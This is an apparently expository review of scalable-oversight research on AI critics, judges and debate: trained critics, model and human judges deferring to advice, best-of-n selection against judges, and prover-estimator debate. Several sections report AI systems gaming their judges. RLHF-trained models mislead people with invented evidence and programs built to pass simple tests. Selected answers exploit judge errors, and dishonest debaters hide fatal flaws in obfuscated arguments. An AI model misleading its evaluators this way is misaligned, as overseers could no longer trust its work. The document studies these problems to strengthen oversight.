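A failed conversation doesn't show which action caused the failure. To label individual actions, the researchers had a group of larger models check for made-up information, broken company rules and the wrong choice of tool. These models could also see privileged information, such as the correct sequence of actions, when it was available. The critic learned to reproduce their verdicts and explanations using only what the agent would know at that point. It was trained by imitation, with no reward for persuading the agent or improving the outcome.

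The experiments show how much harm false alarms can do. Judging by the shares that Saeidi and colleagues report, GPT-4.1 objected to about 66% of the valid actions when prompted to act as the critic, while their trained 8B critic objected to about 15%. The next table shows how a Qwen3-32B agent performed across four kinds of customer service. The last column counts only tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts.

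| Critic | Success in a single attempt | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| CAST, 4B | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| CAST, 8B | 30.4% | 19.5% |

GPT-4.1 made the agent worse by making it reconsider actions that were already right. The trained critics didn't make the agent more likely to succeed in a single attempt, but they made it more consistent.

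The researchers also trained smaller agents with the critic's help, using only retail tasks, and the results were mixed. In telecommunications, an 8B agent with its critic completed 27.8% of tasks in all four attempts, compared with 5.6% for the original model, although there were only 18 tasks. On airline tasks, the original 4B model scored 24.0%, while the trained agent and critic together scored 10.0%. Even on retail tasks, the trained 4B agent was more consistent without the critic (16.5%) than with it (9.6%).

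### Where the truth comes from

Each of these methods depends on some outside source of truth during training, although the critic can work without it afterwards.

| Method | What the training relies on |
|---|---|
| CTRL | Tests that run the code |
| Critique-RL | Known final answers |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts' scores for proofs and for critiques, then automatic labels from models trained on those scores |
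| Weak-critic distillation | A check that the revised answer is correct |
| CAST | Whether the task succeeded, and the correct actions where available |

This matters most for weak critics, because Jin and colleagues present their method as a way to supervise models when reliable labels are unavailable. The critic doesn't need to know the answer, but someone must know it to filter out the misleading critiques. Without that filter, only the usefulness check would remain, and misleading critiques can look useful.

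Developers can create an outside check by having people plant flaws, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT. They can also have the model judge its writing against written rubrics, as Moonshot does for Kimi K2's creative writing, but then the reward depends on the model's own judgment. DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labels are only partly an outside check, since they extend the experts' judgments to proofs that no expert has read.

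Xi and colleagues tried Critique-RL on one task without a single right answer, summarising news articles. In place of known answers, they used a reward model's score for each summary, rescaled to run from 1 to 10. The critic earned more for predicting this score closely and, in Stage II, also for revisions that the reward model scored highly. Its average error in predicting the score fell from 2.77 points to 0.98. On the reward model's original scale, the average summary scored 19.69 without a critic, 19.94 with an untrained critic and 20.81 with the trained one.

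The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the test scores. The experiment therefore shows that a critic can learn to help an answerer score higher with a reward model. If the reward model did not penalize an invented detail in a summary, training would not reward the critic for reporting it, and neither the training reward nor the test score would reveal the problem. To test whether the summaries had really improved, people would have to compare them with the articles.

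## Whether judges check a criticism or defer to it

Even a well-trained critic is sometimes wrong, so the judge has to tell its good criticisms from its bad ones. If the judge believes the critic without checking, the critic is the real overseer, and the judge offers no protection against the critic's mistakes.

Experiments on both models and people suggest that judges often don't check criticisms, or that they check in ways that rarely change their minds.

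### The proposer-critic experiments

Elasky and colleagues tested model judges with the proposer-critic protocol, in which the critic is free to agree. A stronger model wrote and criticised each answer, and a weaker model from the same developer judged it. The researchers first tested three pairings on about 980 competition programming problems, using hidden tests to check the programs, and two on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. In June 2026, they added three pairings on more than 700 difficult maths problems.

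Each judge reached a verdict in each of four conditions. It saw the answer alone, the answer with one critique, the answer with further speeches by its author (consultancy), or the answer with a critique and rebuttals from both sides (full debate).

The researchers scored the verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 for identifying correct answers and its F1 for identifying wrong ones. Opus 4.6 solved 60.8% of its puzzles, so a judge that endorsed every answer would be 60.8% accurate. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.378, the average of 0.756 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

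| Task | Stronger model / judge | Answer alone | One critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
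| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in three of the original five pairings, by 0.14 to 0.16. When the maths results are included, it clearly beat consultancy in five of eight pairings.

Debate compares less favourably with showing the judge only the answer. On maths, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so the critic had not helped this judge. Debate beat consultancy because the author's speeches in consultancy had lowered the judge's score. When the researchers read transcripts from the less capable pairings, they found that these speeches often led judges to agree with wrong answers. A developer can leave such speeches out,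 so the answer alone is the fairer baseline for deciding whether to add a critic. The critic clearly helped in four pairings when measured against that baseline.

In the three original pairings that gained, the judge endorsed a wrong answer on 8% to 19% of all problems after a debate, compared with 16% to 28% after consultancy. It rejected correct answers about as often after debate as after consultancy. Opus 4.5, however, did better with a critique than with the answer alone mainly because the critique made it more trusting, and most of the answers were right. It rejected a correct answer on 21.0% of the puzzles without a critique and 0.8% with one, while its endorsements of wrong answers rose from 16.0% to 19.2%.

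Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three pairings that improved, verdicts with and without the rebuttals matched on 94% to 99% of problems. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, a full debate cost about 5.9 cents per problem, and a single critique cost 2.1 cents. In the smaller Qwen pairing on code, rebuttals changed 104 rejections to endorsements and 28 endorsements to rejections, but macro-F1 did not improve. These results concern verdicts on existing answers, so they don't show whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

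### The dispute over the measure

Julian Michael worried that macro-F1 favours debate. The measure tends to favour judges that accept and reject answers about equally often. A judge that guesses at random usually scores higher if it accepts half of the answers than if it accepts 90% of them, although both judges are useless. Consultancy makes judges more likely to accept answers, so it might score badly for that reason alone.

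Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing on code. A judge guessing at random would have a macro-F1 of 0.498 if it accepted answers as often as the judge did after debates, and 0.487 if it accepted them as often as the judge did after consultancy. The difference in acceptance rates therefore explains about 0.01 of the observed 0.14 difference in macro-F1.

They also recalculated the results using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, however often the judge accepts. In the five pairings that gained, debate beat consultancy by 5.8 to 14.3 percentage points on balanced accuracy and by 2.5 to 10.9 points on ordinary accuracy. The balanced accuracy results answer Michael's objection for the comparison with consultancy, but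 the researchers did not publish the same figures for the comparison with the answer alone.

Another weakness of the maths scores is that they depend only on the final answer. In an earlier pilot, a critic approved a correct final answer without checking the unproved claim that the whole solution relied on. A judge that endorsed that answer would be scored as correct, even though neither the judge nor the critic had verified the reasoning.

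### Two conditions for a gain

Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its criticisms.

Two of the five original pairings gained nothing from a critic. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, so it had little to contribute. Models were better at assessing answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone cannot explain why only some pairings gained.

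The judges also differed in how often they checked for themselves. The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and note whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the three successful pairings, the judge had done so in 78% to 100% of cases. Having a critic seems to have led the gpt-oss judge and the smaller Qwen judge to check less. The gpt-oss judge's rate was 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one, while the Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

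Two cases show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The critic pointed out that the program accepted totals too small to be possible, such as 3 for a tree with three nodes, where the minimum is 5. The larger Qwen judge recalculated the minimum and traced a new test case before rejecting the program. In the other, the critic warned the gpt-oss judge that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge incorrectly replied that the code had a special rule for 0 and endorsed the program with 99% confidence.

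The experiment can't separate the two conditions, because both held in three pairings and both failed in two. Nobody has yet confirmed Claude's labels by hand. But a further test supports the condition about the critic's advantage. On code, the researchers kept the 122B Qwen model's answers and critiques but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model itself. The judge's score when it saw only the answer rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while its score with a critique barely moved, from 0.846 to 0.847. The critic's contribution fell from 0.185 to 0.046 because the better judge could work out most of it alone.

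In all three successful pairings, the judge with a critique also scored within 0.03 of the critic's own score as a classifier. This is equally consistent with a judge that checks each claim and finds most of them sound and with one that copies the critic, since the two would reach different verdicts only when the critic is wrong. In their June update, the researchers write that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", although they had prompted it to verify the answer for itself.

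### When the critic is wrong

Elasky and colleagues report the judge's recall separately for cases where the critic was right and where it was wrong.

| Stronger model / judge | Recall when the critic is right | Recall when the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

As an illustration, treat recall as the chance that the judge reaches the right verdict, and let *c* be the critic's accuracy. The larger Qwen judge is then right with probability

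0.875 × *c* + 0.466 × (1 − *c*) = 0.466 + 0.409 × *c*.

| Critic's accuracy | Judge's accuracy (illustration) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67.1% |
| 70% | 75.2% |
| 90% | 83.4% |
| 100% | 87.5% |

The judge loses about 0.4 points of accuracy for every point the critic loses. A judge who copied the critic would lose a full point, and an independent judge would lose none. The judge is more accurate than the critic until the critic's accuracy reaches about 79%, where the two are equal. Above that, a developer would get more correct verdicts by using the critic's verdict directly.

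The judge still has some value when the critic is good. If the critic were wrong about every answer of a certain kind, perhaps deliberately, a judge that copied it would get all of them wrong, while the Qwen judge, based on these figures, would still get almost half of them right.

The calculation is approximate. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic was right about 89% of the code problems, so the formula gives a judge accuracy of 83%. The judge's actual accuracy was 88%, so the recall figures are evidently not simple accuracies. The critic also tends to be wrong about harder problems, which the judge might have got wrong by itself, so the drop from 0.875 to 0.466 overstates how far the critic misled the judge.

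### People who look for support

A person who uses an AI system can score well without overseeing it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who questioned a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for the others, and people did best when they asked nothing. The researchers suggest that many participants answered if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

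Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. (These figures are made up.) A person who follows the rule will score

40% + 0.6 × 75% = 85%,

which beats the model by 10 points. But the person corrects no mistakes on the other 60% of questions, and the advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. Short conversations are only indirect evidence for the rule, because people may also talk longer about harder questions. On a reading test where few participants could have known the answers, the length of the conversation made no difference.

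Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the smaller one, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. People who talked to it freely were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone.

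The main experiment gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated the probability of each of two answers, read GPT-4's answer and updated their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of the freelancers also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

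The guided group got 73% right and the other group 74%, so neither beat the 75% they would have got by copying GPT-4's answers. The guidance was often poor. On questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the guidance's suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many treated the absence of a contradiction as support. One reasoned that the answer had to be correct because nothing they found contradicted it. A judge could make a similar mistake with a critic's objection by looking it up, finding a few related facts and taking them as proof.

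Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. With no comparison group that researched the questions before seeing it, it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from bias and how much from the difficulty of researching surgery in 20 minutes.

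### Debates about COVID-19

An opposing argument can help when people would otherwise follow a single adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block less than surgical masks. Half of the judges held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued in three rounds, either as two debaters on opposite sides or as one consultant that had a 50% chance of defending the right answer. The judges could ask questions, and the models cited sources.

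Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a consultant went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views benefited most from hearing two sides. Their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debates than after consultancy, whereas the 4.7-point difference for sceptical judges could be due to chance. Mainstream judges switched from a right verdict to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

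The overall figure of 60.0% does not show how strongly the consultant influenced people. Rahman and colleagues break the results down by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer. Combining their groups gives the following percentages.

| Consultant's side | Judges right beforehand | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right (218 sessions) | 61.9% | 83.9% |
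| Wrong (230 sessions) | 60.9% | 37.4% |

A consultant with the right answer raised judges' accuracy by 22 points, and one with the wrong answer lowered it by 23.5, so false arguments swayed the judges about as much as true ones. Because the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random, the gap can't be due to harder claims, as it might be in the Qwen experiment. This is the clearest evidence from either experiment on people that judges defer to an adviser they can't assess.

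Debate worked better because an opponent challenged every false argument, which a critic that is free to agree might not do. Assigning the consultant's side at random also lowered the score for consultancy. If the consultant were right 90% of the time and the judges reacted to it in the same way, they would be right about 79% of the time, which is more than after a debate but less than if they had copied the consultant.

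### Evidence without a verdict

One way to make deference harder is to give judges evidence without a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual errors. An AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy.

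The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When people saw the checker's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where the checker was right and no worse where it was wrong, which raised combined accuracy to 91.3%. For `is_sorted`, the equivalent would be to show the judge the list `[1, 3, 2]` and the function's output without mentioning that the critic had rejected the function.

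As people got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that included the checker's opinion made them perform worse. Evidence also helps only if the judge compares it with the claim. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a finding by Qian and colleagues that model judges accept claims that the cited passage doesn't support.

Showing people several possible answers was less successful. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, took questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it got wrong, so most of the gain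 came from people adopting the model's correct answers.

Xu and colleagues also split questions into parts and asked people about the parts where the model was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but did not raise it on tests that involved detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was deceiving anyone. A critic that breaks an answer into small claims could fail in the same way if each claim is true but the claims together are deceptive.

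### Independent judgment and independent critics

Judges could also commit to a verdict before they read the criticism. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to make their own decision first. All participants in the law and surgery experiment and the COVID-19 experiment made such a decision, and many still followed wrong advice. Neither experiment included a group that skipped this step, so it may still have reduced deference.

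Telling a model judge to think independently gives mixed results. The original prompt in the proposer-critic experiments told the judge to trace the code itself and to distrust the author's defence. A simpler prompt without these instructions raised the Qwen judge's score on the answer alone from 0.661 to 0.746 and roughly halved debate's lead over consultancy. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's score from 0.792 to 0.723, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format. The instruction to check independently may have led the Qwen judge to invent bugs. In one case, the answerer and the critic both correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected the program for overwriting the end of a list, even though the previous line of code prevented this.

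Using a critic from a different model family is the least tested of these remedies. The proposer-critic experiments paired only related models. A commenter suggested that an unrelated critic might raise objections the judge would never think of, but that a judge may follow a related model's arguments more easily. Elasky and colleagues thought related models were more likely to share blind spots and planned to test this, but their June update contains no results. Even if an unrelated critic made different mistakes, a judge that defers to it would still copy them.

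To find out whether judges check a criticism, researchers could keep the answer the same and vary only the criticism. A judge would first assess the answer alone. Different copies of the judge would then see a correct criticism, an equally confident false one, or "I disagree" without reasons. A judge that checks should gain accuracy from the correct criticism, lose little from the false one and hardly react to the unexplained disagreement. If the unexplained disagreement moves the judge as much as the correct criticism does, the reasons make no difference. Repeating the test with an unrelated critic, or without the first assessment, would show whether either remedy, using an unrelated critic or having the judge assess the answer first, works. The COVID-19 experiment came close to this test for people with a single adviser, but the proposer-critic experiments used only the criticisms the critic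 happened to write.

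## What happens when answers and criticisms are optimised to win

Most of the judges described so far read answers and criticisms from models that had not been trained to persuade them. When a model is trained on a judge's verdicts, it is rewarded for whatever the judge accepts. A mistake that the judge makes on one answer in a hundred barely affects a test score, but training can make the answers that cause it much more common. Judge exploitation occurs when a model gains approval in this way without becoming more correct.

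Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 49% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong in a way that impresses the judge more than any correct answer does. Developers draw *n* answers and keep the one that the judge scores highest. This is best-of-n, a cheap stand-in for training. The kept answer is correct if the draw includes at least one correct answer and no misleading one, which has probability

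0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

In this example, which uses made-up shares, the selected answer is correct 50% of the time with one draw, 90% with ten, 37% with 100 and 5% with 300. Selection helps at first, but heavy selection mostly finds wrong answers that the judge can't detect. A protocol can therefore do well with untrained participants and still fail in training.

### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people. (This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied critiques of critiques.) They trained small models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on people's judgments of such arguments or on their general preferences between chatbot replies. In the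 other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. The researchers used only these tests because people checking code tend to try only a few simple cases.

People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were barely more accurate. The next table shows how often people were wrong. Its middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

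| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people approved | All verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward for convincing arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, reward for general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained models' wrong arguments were more consistent, their invented evidence was more convincing, and their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass simple tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

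Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and found serious problems with the story task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward model never received the story. The model being trained received only the opening, which lacked the information needed for about 86–88% of the questions. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could mainly learn to make its answers convincing.

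They reran the story experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer answering model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of judge exploitation. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but may not fully explain the original decline.

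Chandna and colleagues did not use human judges in their rerun or repeat the programming experiment, although they found that about a third of that experiment's problem descriptions were also cut short. They accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead. The original study's first author told them that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in earlier work had also lacked it. Even so, the rise in human error is a poor guide to the effects of ordinary training. It is better evidence about training against a judge that lacks the facts needed to tell whether an answer is right. A critic could help with that problem by supplying the missing facts.

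### Training models to win debates

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate copies of itself about the same kind of story. As in Khan and colleagues' experiments, only the debaters could read the story, and each had an assigned answer. At each turn, the model being trained wrote two versions of its speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in its side at the end of the debate. The researchers trained a consultant in a similar way, but with no opponent.

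Debate training made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate, while consultancy training made no measurable difference. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words as before. The trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

The researchers also tested the models with GPT-4o as the judge, which had played no part in the training. The debaters' success with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with the original judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they had learned worked mainly on the original judge.

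Arnesen and colleagues then examined why debate worked better. Across all stages of training, judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant, and 72% when the researchers combined separate verdicts on two consultants, one for each side. Judges were right 75% of the time when they could read both consultants together, and 77% after debates. So most of debate's advantage came from having a case for each side, and little came from the debaters' replies to each other. Judges were just as accurate after debates with only one round of speeches, where nobody could reply.

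The experimenters assigned the answers, so this experiment could measure only whether the judge found the right one. In practice, developers train an answerer to give better answers, and a judge can become more accurate without the answers improving.

### A tree of answers, criticisms and rebuttals

In 2026, the scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment measured the answers directly. They used best-of-n because training strong models under every variant of a protocol would be expensive. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 criticisms of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. Each question therefore required more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500.

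The critic had instructions to argue that the answer was wrong and never to concede, and the rebuttals had to defend the answer just as firmly. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether the answer was correct by producing a single word, "yes" or "no". Its score for the answer was

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Let *J*(*a*, *c*) be this score for answer *a* after the judge has read criticism *c*. Ideally, the protocol would select the answer that survives its strongest criticism, which is the answer that achieves

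max over *a* of min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*).

The critic picks the criticism that lowers the score most, and the answerer picks the answer whose lowest score is highest. The judge's scores for the two versions of `is_sorted` might look like this (again, the figures are made up):

| Function | No criticism | Vague criticism | Criticism that cites `[1, 3, 2]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
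| Faulty | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the faulty function outscores the repaired one, 0.85 to 0.80. With criticism, the faulty function's lowest score is 0.10, compared with 0.60 for the repaired function, so the max-min rule selects the repaired one.

To vary how hard each side tries to win, the researchers used best-of-n instead of the exact maximum and minimum. Rank *N* answers from 1 for the lowest score to *N* for the highest. If *n* draws can include the same answer more than once, the chance of keeping the answer with rank *r* is

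(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *r*. Subtracting the chance that every draw ranks below *r* leaves the chance that *r* is the highest rank drawn. With 50 answers and ten draws, the chances are as follows.

| Rank | Calculation | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (highest score) | 1 − 0.98¹⁰ | 18.3% |
| 49 | 0.98¹⁰ − 0.96¹⁰ | 15.2% |
| 40 | 0.80¹⁰ − 0.78¹⁰ | 2.4% |
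| 25 | 0.50¹⁰ − 0.48¹⁰ | 0.03% |

With one draw, each answer has a 2% chance of being selected. With ten draws, the top ten answers have a combined 89% chance. The formula gives these probabilities exactly, so the researchers could increase *n* without generating more text.

The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed, to favour criticisms that lower the score. For each answer, the researchers averaged the judge's scores, weighted by these probabilities. They ranked the answers by this average, applied best-of-n, and calculated the chance that the kept answer was correct. Adding rebuttals extends the tree by one level, where the answerer chooses again.

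### Results on code, puzzles and proofs

The main experiment used 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong. They came from LiveCodeBench (competition programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean). The table shows how the accuracy of the chosen answers changed.

| Task | Optimising against the judge alone | Adding a critic | Optimising the critic | Adding rebuttals |
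|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Fell, while the judge's approval rose | Recovered | No clear gain | Rose further |
| Grid puzzles | Rose by about 20 points | Rose further | No clear gain | Rose further |
| Lean proofs | Signs of judge exploitation | Improved | No clear gain | Fell, while approval rose |

The programming results show directly, on a small scale, that a judge can be exploited and that a critic can reduce the exploitation. The grid puzzles show that optimising against even a weak judge can be useful if its mistakes don't happen to favour wrong answers.

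A longer exchange also uses more computation, so for comparison the researchers gave the answerer a matching amount of extra thinking time. The critic and rebuttals still helped more than extra thinking on programming and grid puzzles, but less on the Lean proofs.

Optimising the critic made surprisingly little difference, given that the strongest criticism should be the one that exposes a wrong answer. One reason may be that the critic was already quite effective before optimisation. With *n* = 1, the formula weights all 50 criticisms equally, so each answer's score was an average over 50 attempts to refute it. In a follow-up analysis in the comments, this averaging accounted for most of the benefit, and choosing the harshest criticism added little, except perhaps on programming with rebuttals. In the `is_sorted` example, averaging the two criticisms already gives the repaired function the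 higher score, 0.65 to 0.43.

Stronger criticism helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the critic could sometimes work out a counterexample. On another question, even the strongest critic couldn't find one, and optimising the critic made the results worse.

One of the successful criticisms also shows how little a one-word judge may check. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a small network. A weak criticism tried several cases, concluded that the program's formula matched each one, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger one tried three points in a row, starting from the middle, and gave the right answer as 4 and the program's as 6. The judge's confidence fell to zero. The program was indeed wrong, but the right answer is 5, because reaching the first end takes one step and crossing to the other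 end takes four on average. The criticism succeeded with a false calculation, and a similar one might also have succeeded against a correct program.

Arcadia Alignment is cautious about these results. With so few questions, the study could easily miss a small benefit from optimising the critic. The general pattern held for 30 randomly chosen questions and for other models, and on programming it also held when the judge could reason before answering. But the researchers had turned off Sonnet's reasoning to save money, so a critic sometimes made several mistaken objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge no longer trusted it.

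Best-of-n also differs from training in that it selects separately for each question, so it can't teach a model a trick that works on the judge everywhere. In training, a trick that succeeds on one question can spread to all of them. The researchers therefore see success under best-of-n as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

### Obfuscated arguments

A critic can also lose because the flaw is too hard to find, even if the judge makes no mistakes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) reports that in experiments with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

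In the earlier debate about counting primes, the honest debater could find the false claim at every step. Suppose instead that a dishonest debater claims a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows one of these claims is false, but can only guess which. If each chosen range is split into ten again, the chance of guessing right three times in a row is one in a thousand.

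The honest critic loses nearly every time, and training would then reward the false answer.

Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier protocol, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. But that gives up the main advantage of debate, that the judge and debaters can concentrate on one small part of a long argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

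Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which the critic doesn't have to locate the flaw. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its case into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator, which takes the critic's place, states how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
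4. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

If the prover calls a probability *p* too low, it gains 1 − *p* when the subclaim turns out to be true and loses *p* when it turns out to be false. If it calls the probability too high, the signs reverse. The estimator gains whatever the prover loses. Only the last round uses a person's judgment. In earlier rounds, the estimator's probabilities for the next set of subclaims replace that judgment, so the prover gains if the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent.

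Suppose the prover has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while also stating that they can't all be true, which defeats the main claim. If the prover picks a subclaim and calls 90% too low, its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can gain an advantage only by knowing something the estimator has missed, so an argument that confuses both players does not help the prover.

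However, the estimator can defeat a sound argument by slightly doubting many of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if giving each subclaim at most an ε chance of being wrong gives the conclusion at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. If two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, so a 5% doubt about every study creates at most a 20% doubt about the conclusion. An argument with 20 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 20, so a 5% doubt about each step can create up to 100% doubt about the conclusion. The protocol can't distinguish correct but unstable arguments from obfuscated ones, so it rejects both.

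When the prover can find a stable argument and knows whether each subclaim is true, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least

1 / ρ^(*d* + 1),

where *d* is the depth of the debate. For a ρ of 4 and a depth of 3, that is about 0.004, when the last round alone can be worth up to 1. A difference this small could be hard to learn from if the judge's verdicts are noisy.

The other half of the guarantee is that an estimator using only moderately more computation than a dishonest prover can stop it from profiting. But the estimator's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each step. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

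The July 2026 revision also corrects the main theorem, which was wrong because of how an earlier version defined stability. The corrected theorem describes the game's incentives, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find the strategies involved.

### A first attempt at training the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play this game. They describe their work as the game's first complete test. They used the same set of stories as the debate experiments. Larger models stood in for the human judge and checked the final subclaims.

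The estimator was trained to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. During training, the score fluctuated without clearly improving, and the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was negative or close to zero, and the smallest prover hardly changed from the original model. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

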